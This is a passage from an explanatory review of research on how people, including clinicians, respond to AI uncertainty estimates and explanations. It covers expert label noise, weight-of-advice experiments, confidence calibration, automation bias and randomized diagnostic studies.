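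More information can make experts more overconfident. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* describes a classic experiment by Oskamp, who gave clinicians information about one patient in stages. Their confidence rose substantially at each stage, but their accuracy rose only a little. A blood test that narrows a model's range of risk scores may therefore make a doctor more certain but not much more accurate.

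### How disagreement limits a model

Disagreement among the experts who label past cases adds to data uncertainty and limits how well a model can score on a test. Suppose a hospital labels each skin lesion with the opinion of one pathologist, picked at random from the German panel. A model that always gave the panel's most common answer would match the label every time on the 424 lesions where all eight agreed, seven times in eight on the 142 where seven agreed, and so on. It would score between 85% and 87% over all 792 lesions, but at most 74% on non-invasive melanomas. A model could do better only by learning the habits of the particular pathologists who supplied the labels.

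*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* also found that noise in the human labels changed the measured performance of both people and ChatGPT, often by statistically significant amounts.

The usual remedy is a majority vote, which removes some random variation but needs a rule for ties. In the study by Haggenmüller and colleagues, the panel reached no majority on 72 lesions, so the most experienced member decided. That pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any other member, and 37 of the 72 lesions received that label. The pathologist's level noise thus became systematic in the labels for the hardest cases, and a model trained on them would learn it.

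A majority vote also gives a lesion with five votes for melanoma out of eight the same label as one with eight. A *soft label* keeps the difference by recording the share of votes, *q*, here 0.625. During training, the model then pays this penalty for predicting a probability *p*:

*penalty = −[q × log p + (1 − q) × log(1 − p)]*

The penalty is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the model learns to predict 62.5%. With the majority label, *q* is 1 and the model learns to predict as close to 100% as it can.

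The 62.5% is the share of experts who voted for melanoma, not the chance of melanoma. If all eight pathologists were only 60% sure of melanoma, all eight would vote for it and the soft label would be 100%. Asking each expert for a probability avoids this, but takes more of their time. Another approach is to model the experts themselves. Ulery and colleagues describe a type of statistical model that uses the answers to estimate each case's hidden position on a scale and each expert's personal threshold. Such a model can help distinguish a borderline case from a strict reader if the same experts judge many of the same cases.

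### When the correction is uncertain

Some systems let a person correct the AI while it is working. A *concept-based model* first estimates facts that a person can check, such as whether an X-ray shows a lung lesion, and then uses them to predict the diagnosis. If a radiologist sees that one of these estimates is wrong, they can replace it with their own, and the model recalculates the diagnosis.

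Developers usually assume that an expert's correction is certain. Suppose a model calculates the risk of a disease as 0.10 + 0.80 × the probability of a lesion, and estimates that probability at 0.30, so the risk is 34%. A radiologist who thinks there is a lesion changes the 0.30 to 1, and the risk rises to 90%. If the radiologist was only 70% sure, the risk should have been 66%.

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, tested what happens without this assumption. They first simulated uncertain corrections on chest X-rays and handwritten digits. Models trained only on labels marked as certain benefited much less from uncertain corrections, even when the uncertainty was small. Training on uncertain labels restored some of the benefit, but too much uncertainty in training did harm.

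The researchers then used photographs of 200 bird species, for which people had described features such as beak shape and marked each answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". The model takes numbers as input, and its accuracy sometimes changed dramatically depending on the number the researchers chose for "probably". Corrections pooled from many people worked markedly better than one person's. However, the pooled answers were averages for the whole species, so they may have revealed part of the answer the model was supposed to find.

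In one study, 89 online participants each described 28 features of two birds by dragging bars to show how likely each option was. They tended to give unlikely options too low a probability and likely ones too high, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. Some of their corrections turned a wrong prediction into a right one, and others did the reverse. Models trained on uncertain labels handled the corrections better, but still not well. The participants were not bird experts, and the models usually got about half of the photographs wrong, so the results are weak evidence of how often a radiologist's corrections would do harm. Most of the systems in the 2026 review of adaptive systems described earlier do not model their users' uncertainty.

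### When nobody knows the right answer

Fingerprint researchers can count errors because they know whose finger made each print. Most expert judgements can be checked only for agreement, and experts can agree and still be wrong. In the German study, a surgeon had already removed every lesion, so nobody could find out which ones would have spread.

Expert standards also change. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study in which pathologists re-examined lesions from 20 years earlier without seeing the original diagnosis. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the lesions originally called abnormal moles. The comparison cannot show whether the earlier pathologists missed cancers or the later ones diagnosed too many. A criminal sentence may have no correct answer, but it is reasonable to expect two courts to treat the same defendant alike.

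For one tumour in Bänfer and colleagues' course, the answer marked correct depended on whose opinion counted as the truth. A panel of three experts from the company that makes the PD-L1 test had agreed on a score of 60%, above the treatment cut-off. The participating pathologists' average score was 44.6%, and 48% of them placed the tumour below the cut-off. The course marked those pathologists wrong, but finding out whether they were would require evidence from outside the panel, such as how patients with similar tumours responded to the drug.

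## Laboratory experiments: what people do when shown an AI's uncertainty

In laboratory experiments, researchers give people an AI's advice, with or without a statement of how uncertain it is, and record what they do with it. Usually, a participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again, so the researchers can measure how far the advice moved the participant's answer. They assign participants at random to different versions of the advice, so any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the version.

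### Measuring how far people follow advice

When the answer is a number, the standard measure is the *weight of advice*:

*weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)*

Suppose someone guesses that a house is worth $300,000, the AI estimates $400,000, and the person settles on $350,000. The weight of advice is 50,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

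On yes-or-no questions, people can't move partway toward an AI's answer, so researchers count how often they switch to it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, uses three measures of this kind. In an invented example, a person and an AI disagree on 30 cases, and the AI is right on 20. The person switches to the AI's answer 12 times when it is right and 4 times when it is wrong. The *switch fraction* is 16 out of 30, or 53%. The person accepted 60% of the correct advice (12 of 20) and kept 60% of their own correct answers against wrong advice (6 of 10). The switch fraction measures how much the person relied on the AI, and the other two figures measure whether they relied on it in the right cases.

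### House prices with two kinds of uncertainty

*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments, with 80 people each, that tested whether people respond differently to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Participants estimated house prices from the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the living space and the typical income in the area. They then saw a price range from an AI and could revise their estimate. To calculate how much weight participants gave the AI's advice, the researchers used the middle of the range.

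In the first experiment, the researchers made up the advice. The stated uncertainty ran from 3% to 90%, and an uncertainty of 3% on a $100,000 house gave a range of $97,000 to $103,000. They moved the middle of each range away from the true price by three-quarters of the stated uncertainty, so less certain advice was also less accurate. They told half of the participants that the uncertainty was "data uncertainty" (aleatoric) and the other half that it was "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). Everyone had to pass a test on what their term meant before estimating the prices of 12 houses.

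The table shows the weights of advice that follow from the researchers' fitted model.

| First guess | Label | Weight at 10% uncertainty | Weight at 90% uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the AI's range | Data uncertainty | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Outside the AI's range | Knowledge uncertainty | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Inside the AI's range | Data uncertainty | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Inside the AI's range | Knowledge uncertainty | 0.29 | 0.24 |

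People whose first guess lay outside the range relied less on the AI as its uncertainty grew. The label made no statistically significant difference. People whose first guess lay inside the range changed their guesses much less, however uncertain the AI was.

This last result is partly due to the measure. If the range is $280,000 to $520,000, someone who keeps a first guess of $300,000 gets a weight of 0, even though that guess is within the AI's range. But Holstein and colleagues also warn that a wider range is more likely to contain the person's first guess. Someone who guesses $300,000 and sees a range of $100,000 to $700,000 learns almost nothing, but may feel that the AI agrees.

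The second experiment used 16 apartments. Half of the participants saw only a price range, and the other half also saw a separate level for each kind of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". Average reliance was about the same in both groups, with a weight of 0.48 for the range alone and 0.45 when the levels were added. Among people who saw the levels, the average weight was 0.88 when both kinds of uncertainty were very low. When both were very high, the average was 0.18 and the median was 0, so at least half of those estimates did not change.

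Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty reduced reliance by similar amounts. However, people who saw the two separately rejected the advice outright more often when uncertainty was high. This result came from an exploratory analysis. After correction for multiple tests, it was significant at the 0.05 level for aleatoric uncertainty (p = 0.026) but not quite for epistemic uncertainty (p = 0.053).

### What a sample of 80 could miss

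The study was too small to rule out a substantial effect of the label. In the first experiment, among people whose first guess was outside the range, going from no uncertainty to 100% uncertainty lowered the weight of advice by 0.34 under the data label and by 0.51 under the knowledge label. The difference of 0.17 had a standard error of about 0.10, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.02 to 0.36. The label might therefore make no practical difference, or uncertainty might reduce reliance up to twice as steeply under the knowledge label.

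A common rule is that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. For the difference between the labels, that is 0.27, which is most of the effect of uncertainty under the data label. The experiment could therefore reliably detect only a very large difference.

The task also gave people little reason to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. The doctor in the sepsis example can use the distinction to decide whether to order a blood test or consult a specialist. Participants in the house-price experiments could not collect more facts or ask anyone else. They could only decide how much weight to give the advice, and total uncertainty is a sensible guide for that decision. The experiments therefore did not test whether doctors would use the distinction to choose their next step. Holstein and colleagues also measured only reliance, not whether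 people's final estimates were more accurate.

### Uncertainty about a word, a step or a whole answer

A language model may be more certain of some claims in an answer than of others. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of showing these differences in an experiment with 192 people, split into four groups of 48. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from written answers by GPT-4o-mini, a small model several generations old by late 2026. The researchers chose the questions so that four of the eight AI answers were wrong. Participants could click on links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

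One group saw no information about uncertainty. A second saw uncertain words highlighted in red, with darker red for words the model had given a lower probability. A third saw the answer as a diagram, with a main claim linked to the arguments for and against it and an uncertainty score on each. The fourth saw a single bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Correct final answers |
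|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 4.25 | 66% |
| Each word | 73% | 4.16 | 65% |
| Each argument | 67% | 3.96 | 65% |
| The whole answer | 66% | 4.09 | 62% |

Highlighting words significantly increased agreement with the AI, even though half of the answers were wrong and a warning should have reduced agreement. The diagram and the bar lowered people's confidence in their own answers without changing how often they agreed with the AI. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

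The diagram also reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people shown no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check. If so, it was a poor substitute for looking at other sources, because the same model produced the answer, the arguments and their scores.

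The effect of the highlighted words on people's accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. The words raised agreement with correct answers from 83% to 89% and agreement with wrong answers from 52% to 57%. The AI gave four right answers and four wrong ones, so the gain and the loss cancelled. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have risen from about 79% to 84%. An experiment that includes many AI errors shows overreliance clearly but can make a display look less useful than it would be with a more accurate model.

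The four groups differed in more than the level of detail. The word scores came from the model's internal probabilities, the other scores came from asking the model to rate itself, and each display looked different. The study therefore compares three complete designs and cannot isolate the effect of level of detail. The researchers chose a sample size to detect a doubling of the odds of agreement, but the increase they found was smaller (an odds ratio of 1.62). They also tested many outcomes, so a larger study is needed to confirm the size of this effect.

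### Numbers, needles and dots

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, studied whether the way uncertainty is drawn matters when the underlying uncertainty is the same. They first checked that showing uncertainty helped at all, by asking 445 people to predict whether a person had a high income, whether a borrower was a good credit risk, or whether a student would pass. Some people had no AI, some saw its prediction, and some saw the prediction with its uncertainty. Everyone learned after each answer whether it was right.

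Showing people the AI's prediction alone improved their accuracy considerably. Adding its uncertainty improved accuracy slightly more, though this gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Adding uncertainty also brought people's confidence closer to their actual accuracy.

In a second experiment, 600 people saw the uncertainty either as a single value or as a spread of values, and either as a needle on a dial or as a set of dots. Neither choice made a significant difference to accuracy, although the researchers had expected the spread to work better than the single value, and dots to show the spread better than a needle. Each comparison had 300 people on each side, so this is stronger evidence against a large effect than the house-price experiments gave. The result applies only to these four similar displays of one probability, not to displays that differ as much as a bar, a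 diagram and a page of highlighted words.

The uncertainty estimates in these experiments were also unusually good. Marusich and colleagues produced them by running the model on 100 slightly altered copies of each record, then used the known outcomes to confirm that the estimates separated right predictions from wrong ones. A hospital cannot run that check for a patient whose outcome it doesn't know yet.

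### When the stated uncertainty is wrong

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, studied whether people can learn to correct for an AI whose confidence scores are misleading. In the experiment, 200 participants each completed 50 trials. On each trial, they watched moving coloured dots for one second and saw which colour the AI chose as the most common, with its confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and were then told whether they were correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so people could succeed only by learning what the scores meant.

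The AI was right half of the time in every group. Depending on the group, its confidence scores were accurate enough to be useful, too high, too low, or reversed (high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong).

| Confidence scores | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

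Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a formula for how a person turns a stated confidence *c* into a belief *v* about how likely the AI is to be right:

*log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))*

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is their sensitivity to its scores. At the start, *b* was about 0.60 and *w* about 0.69, so a person who saw a score of 60% gave the AI about a 71% chance of being right. After each trial, both values shift in proportion to the error in the person's belief. With the overconfident AI, the learning rate for trust was 0.46 when the AI was wrong, so someone who gave it a 71% chance and then saw it fail would lower *b* by 0.46 × 0.71, or 0.33. By the end, *b* had fallen to −1.9 and *w* had risen to about 2.8, so a person who saw the same score of 60% gave the AI only about a 32% chance of being right.

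People corrected well for scores that were consistently too high or too low, but reversed scores were much harder to correct for. Among people shown reversed scores, 44% failed to learn the pattern, and most of those who failed came to ignore the scores instead of reading them backwards.

The task made learning easier than it would be on a ward. The scores separated right from wrong answers so well that a perfect observer could have judged 97% of trials correctly, and participants learned the correct answer within seconds. A doctor may wait days to learn whether a patient had sepsis. If the doctor gave antibiotics, it may never become clear.

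People can adjust their general trust to allow for a score that is always 10 points too high, but that adjustment doesn't correct a score that is wrong about particular cases. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied the second kind of error with a puzzle. A person who can see the finished pattern tells an AI which piece to place, and the AI can see the pieces but not the pattern. The study had 210 people read recorded exchanges with GPT-4.1 and decide whether they would accept each move. About 36% of the moves were correct. Most groups could not see the board and had to rely on the AI's message.

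| What people saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with doubt expressed on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with doubt expressed when the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

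With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Expressions of doubt helped greatly when the researchers placed them only on wrong moves, which required knowing the right answers. Doubts based on the model's own uncertainty helped much less. They appeared on 42 moves, and 29 of those (69%) were wrong. Since about 64% of all the moves were wrong, this was barely better than placing the doubts at random.

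Poelitz and colleagues conclude that poorly targeted doubts can do more harm than good. The table suggests the same, since people accepted fewer correct moves. But the drop in their ability to tell right from wrong moves, compared with the group that saw only the precise description, was not statistically significant. The evidence is stronger that people respond to an expression of doubt wherever it appears, so its value depends on the quality of the estimate behind it.

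### How an AI's confidence changes people's own

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that a person's own confidence is connected to the AI's, though the experiments so far treat the two as separate. In their study, 270 people predicted whether others earned more than $50,000 a year, in three rounds of 40 questions. People worked alone in the first and third rounds. In the second, they gave their own answer and confidence, then saw the AI's. The AI was right on 80% of the questions and its average confidence was also 80%.

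During the second round, people's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's average of 80%. In the third round, without the AI, it moved part of the way back but stayed closer to 80% than at the start. When people learned after each question whether they had been right, the shift was smaller, and by the third round it was no longer significant.

Their accuracy didn't change. They were right about 64% of the time on their own answers, so the shift in confidence could make some people worse calibrated and others better. Someone who moved from 65% to 78% confidence would become overconfident, while someone who moved from 95% to 85% would become less overconfident.

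This matters for systems that let the more confident party decide, as one version of the experiment did. Suppose a person is right 64% of the time and is usually 70% confident, while an AI is right 80% of the time and is 80% confident. The AI would normally make the final decision. But if working with the AI raised the person's confidence to 82%, the person would decide instead, despite being less accurate.

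Everyone in the experiment worked with an AI of the same average confidence, and no group did the second round without an AI, so the design cannot fully rule out that practice alone would have shifted people's confidence. The fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* similarly found that people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI stated high certainty.

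In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were more confident before they saw the AI's answer were less likely to adopt it when it conflicted with their own. The odds ratio was 0.58, which would lower a 50% chance of switching to 37%. The analysis covers only 206 answers from 27 people and was not planned in advance. Together with the shift in confidence, this result suggests that an AI could make people more resistant to its later advice.

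*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer questions. Access to an AI nearly eliminated their willingness to decline, even though its advice was usually wrong. When accuracy earned no money, people with the AI answered more questions but were right only about a third as often as people without it. Paying people for accuracy made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still declined far less often than people without the AI. If doctors reacted the same way, a hospital that relies on them to flag cases they are unsure about would get fewer of those flags.

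### Why the results conflict

Earlier experiments also had mixed results on whether stated confidence helps. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes one in which the model's overall accuracy affected people's trust but its confidence scores hardly did. In another, the scores helped people trust the right predictions but did not by themselves improve the decisions people and the AI made together. In a third, people became more accurate when the AI overstated its confidence, which can happen when the AI is better than they are and they follow it too little.

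The benefit of showing an AI's uncertainty depends largely on whether the person knows something the AI does not. Suppose an AI makes 100 predictions. It is confident about 80 and gets 90% of them right, and it is unsure about the other 20 and gets 55% right. Someone who always follows it gets 72 + 11 = 83 right. If the person decides the 20 unsure cases and also gets 55% right, the total is still 83, however well the AI shows its uncertainty. If the person gets 75% of those cases right, for example because they have examined the patient, the total rises to 87.

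In Marusich and colleagues' experiments, people saw the same facts as the AI. Only 2 of the 150 people who saw only its predictions were more accurate than the AI, and only 7 of the 148 who also saw its uncertainty were. Poelitz and colleagues cite an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues in which people used the AI's confidence sensibly but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In the puzzle, by contrast, the person knew which piece they had meant and the AI did not, so they could use that knowledge when the AI showed uncertainty in the right place.

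The medical questions in Villavicencio and colleagues' study fall between these cases. Participants could look for information that the AI's answer lacked, but prompting people to check helps only if they can judge what they find. None of the participants had a medical occupation, and some who checked carefully still chose the wrong answer. One person reported careful searches and high confidence but got half of the questions right.

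Expertise could help or hinder people who are shown an AI's uncertainty. Doctors are more likely than volunteers to have useful knowledge about a case that is difficult for the AI, but they may also hold more firmly to their first opinion, whether or not it is right. None of these experiments tested clinicians, so their responses to explanations and their stated preferences need separate studies.

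### Online volunteers and simulated advice

Online experiments are a good way to test whether changing the display changes behaviour, because researchers can quickly recruit hundreds of people, assign them at random, and give everyone in a group the same advice. But the volunteers have little at stake. In the dot experiment, people received one cent for each correct answer. In the first house-price experiment, the base payment was $2, plus a $1.30 bonus for the top 10%. Wrong answers harmed nobody. Each person also took part in only one short session.

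The volunteers who finish are also a selected group. Villavicencio and colleagues required a university degree and excluded 83 of their 275 recruits for failing screening or attention checks. Holstein and colleagues excluded anyone who twice failed the test on the kinds of uncertainty. Their participants probably understood the two terms better than most users of a real system, which makes it more notable that the labels had no clear effect.

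Simulated advice lets researchers set exactly how accurate the AI is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the program simulates a calibrated adviser by picking a confidence between 50% and 95% and making the advice correct with that probability. For an overconfident adviser, it shows the same confidence but draws a lower, hidden probability of being correct. When the screen shows 80%, the overconfident adviser is right about 70% of the time.

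This control helps show how people react to a given kind of error, but a random draw does not reproduce the patterns in real errors, which may be concentrated in one group of patients or come from a fault in the labels. Holstein and colleagues also set the two kinds of uncertainty independently, whereas a real model that has seen few similar cases may estimate both badly.

In the house-price experiments, the researchers also made the narrow ranges the most accurate, so it was sensible to rely on them more. A model with a systematic error can give a narrow range around a wrong answer, as the ensembles in earlier sections did when all their members made the same mistake. People who behaved like Holstein and colleagues' participants would follow that answer most closely.

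## Randomized studies with experts: how explanations affect decisions

Clinicians have special knowledge of their task, unlike most of the volunteers in the experiments on stated confidence. Some AI products now give clinicians reasons along with a prediction. These reasons could help a clinician notice a wrong prediction, for example if the reasons make no medical sense, but they could also make a wrong prediction more convincing. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny is called *automation bias*.

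A persuasive display can make people accept both more right answers and more wrong ones, as the highlighted words did in the medical-question experiment. Average accuracy combines these two effects, so researchers need to count separately how often experts follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

### Written reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists the same 20 cases (2,020 assessments in total). Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group (24 people) worked alone. The other three saw output from GPT-4, a language model several generations old by late 2026, with its mistakes left in. Of these, one group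 (24) saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another (30) saw the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification, and the third (23) saw a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis.

| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone (95% interval) | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
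| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Written reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91% to 94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns reflect whether the explanation that came with the diagnosis was itself correct.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors. The table supports this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with written reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. The 7.2-point advantage of written reasoning over the bare diagnosis seems to have come from the cases where GPT-4 was right. With written reasoning, GPT-4 was right in one more of the 20 cases, and radiologists accepted its right answers more often.

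This comparison is rough, because GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes in each format. It was wrong on only four cases when it wrote out its reasoning, so the 30% comes from 92 answers. After adjusting for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the researchers found that radiologists with written reasoning still had about 1.7 times the odds of a correct answer compared with those who saw a bare diagnosis. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only cases on which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy on those cases was 90% with a bare diagnosis, 96% with the list and 94% with written reasoning, compared with 78% for radiologists working alone. The researchers point out that this restriction discards the cases where the format made the most difference.

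There is stronger evidence that the list did harm when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was lower on the list, but radiologists still mostly chose the first. They rated the three formats about equally helpful, so asking them which they preferred would not have revealed the problem. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups.

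### Models that researchers made wrong on purpose

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately built models with a known fault and tested whether an explanation would expose it. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read up to nine *vignettes*, which are written cases based on patients, here hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians saw each patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, then judged how likely three causes were: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

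According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the first two vignettes had no AI, the next six did, and the last had a clinical consultation instead. Three of the six AI vignettes used a reasonably accurate model and three used a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned half of the clinicians to also see a heat map of the X-ray.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age but presented it as a predictor of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, so a clinician who studied the map had a good reason to reject the prediction.

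| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Accurate model | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Accurate model and heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model and heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased models, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may therefore have done nothing, or recovered up to about two-thirds of the loss. They helped by a similar amount (1.5 points) when the model was accurate, so there is little sign that they helped clinicians tell a sound prediction from an unsound one.

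The heat maps correctly showed what the models had used, but that was not enough, because clinicians also had to understand what the colours meant and conclude that the model was at fault. The clinicians had laboratory results and symptoms that pointed to the true cause, yet their accuracy still fell by 11 points. This matters for regulation because the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it.

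### Neurosurgeons reading brain scans

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons and trainees to judge from MRI scans whether each of 25 brain tumours was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma. For each scan, the doctors first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing a heat map. Comparing the answers at each stage makes it possible to count the errors that the heat map helped them catch. The heat map came from the explanation method most faithful to the model among 16 that the researchers had compared.

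The experts' average accuracy was 82.5% without the AI, 87.7% with its answer, and 88.5% when they also saw the heat map. The gain from the answer was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the further gain from the heat map was not (p = 0.35). The AI itself was right on 88.0% of the scans.

| | Doctor right alone | Doctor right after the AI's answer | Doctor right after the heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
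| AI right (670 decisions) | 576 (86%) | 612 (91%) | 616 (92%) |
| AI wrong (89 decisions) | 50 (56%) | 42 (47%) | 43 (48%) |

The AI's answer led doctors to correct 36 mistakes and to abandon 8 right answers. On balance, the heat map restored only one of those 8. Doctors changed 13 of 759 decisions after seeing it, 9 for the better and 4 for the worse. Jin and colleagues say that the maps gave no explicit reasons or descriptions of clinical features that would help a doctor spot a wrong prediction. Doctors rated how well each map matched their own judgement, and the same map often got very different ratings. In the paper's examples, a map for a wrong prediction scored 6.7 out of 10 and a map for a correct one scored 3.1.

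All the doctors went through the stages in the same order, and the researchers did not randomize who saw the heat map. The doctors had already considered the scan twice by the time the map appeared, so it had less room to change their decisions. Only 15% of the doctors contacted took part, and the rest may have been less interested in AI.

### False explanations for insulin doses

An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is sound. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested this with eight clinicians, four with one to three years of experience and four with more. In the main part of the study, the clinicians first chose insulin doses for 40 patients on their own, then with an AI's suggested dose, and then with that dose and a list of the factors behind it. At least a week passed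 between stages. The researchers measured how far each dose was from the one three specialists had agreed on.

| | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| With the AI's dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| With the AI's dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the AI's dose alone, but clinicians' confidence kept rising. Only the less experienced clinicians became significantly more accurate with the full system.

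For ten more tests, the researchers shuffled the explanations, pairing each factor with another factor's contribution, and specialists checked that none of the shuffled explanations was medically plausible. The AI's doses came from the same system as before, and nobody told the clinicians that the explanations were false. The benefit of the explanations, measured by a score that combined accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases became a loss. The less experienced clinicians were most affected.

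This experiment is small, and shuffling produces worse errors than a hospital would usually see. But the finding makes the instability of SHAP and LIME more serious, because a misleading list of reasons might lead a doctor to change a correct dose.

He and colleagues had also built rules from medical guidelines into their explanation method, for example to stop it from treating a rise in blood glucose as a reason for less insulin. In a review of 40 cases by three specialists, the share of explanations that were fully correct by medical standards rose from 53% to 74%. This makes the explanations easier to believe but may hide faults in the model, and a clinician would need to know if the model did lower the dose when glucose rose. Clinicians could at least have spotted the biased models from Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps, because nobody had corrected the maps to highlight the lungs.

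### Trust and responsibility

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied why explanations might increase automation bias. Their 200 online participants were not experts. For each of 12 used cars, participants judged whether it was worth more or less than $15,000, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. About half, chosen at random, also saw a SHAP explanation. The researchers altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time, and did not tell participants which answers were right.

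On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times in the 12 tasks, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. After the tasks, they rated how transparent the AI seemed, how competent they thought it was, and how far they held it responsible for the result. Matschak and colleagues then fitted a model of how these ratings were connected to harmful switches. Each weight shows how much one measure rises or falls with another when the rest stay the same:

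*total = direct link + link through trust + link through responsibility*

*0.173 = −0.255 + (0.796 × 0.265) + (0.664 × 0.327)*

The direct link is negative, so among people with equal trust, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches. But people who found it more transparent also trusted it more (0.796) and assigned it more responsibility (0.664), and both were linked to more harmful switches. These two indirect links outweighed the direct one. The total link for helpful switches (0.174) was almost the same as for harmful ones, which suggests that people who saw the AI as transparent followed it more in general but were no better at choosing when to follow it.

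The evidence for this account is weaker than the weights suggest. The researchers randomized only whether people saw an explanation. Seeing one had a modest effect on perceived transparency (0.192), and its correlation with harmful switches (0.105) was too small to distinguish from zero with 200 people. The other links come from ratings people gave after the tasks, so someone who had often followed the AI may have rated it as competent to justify doing so. The study shows a plausible route to automation bias, but it does not show that explanations caused worse decisions.

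### What the pooled studies find

Many experiments compare people who have an AI and its explanations with people who have no AI. This comparison exaggerates the value of explanations, because much of the gain comes from the AI's prediction. The neurosurgeons gained 6.0 points, 5.2 of them before they saw a heat map. With Jabbour and colleagues' accurate model, the prediction alone accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points gained.

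*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) pooled experiments on classification tasks and found that people performed better with explained AI than without AI, but that the explanations were not the main cause. The size of the gain also depended on the studies' risk of bias, so weaknesses in their design may have influenced the average. A newer meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), covers 4,589 participants and makes the same comparison. Haag describes the individual studies as inconsistent, with some reporting improvements and others no effect or harm.

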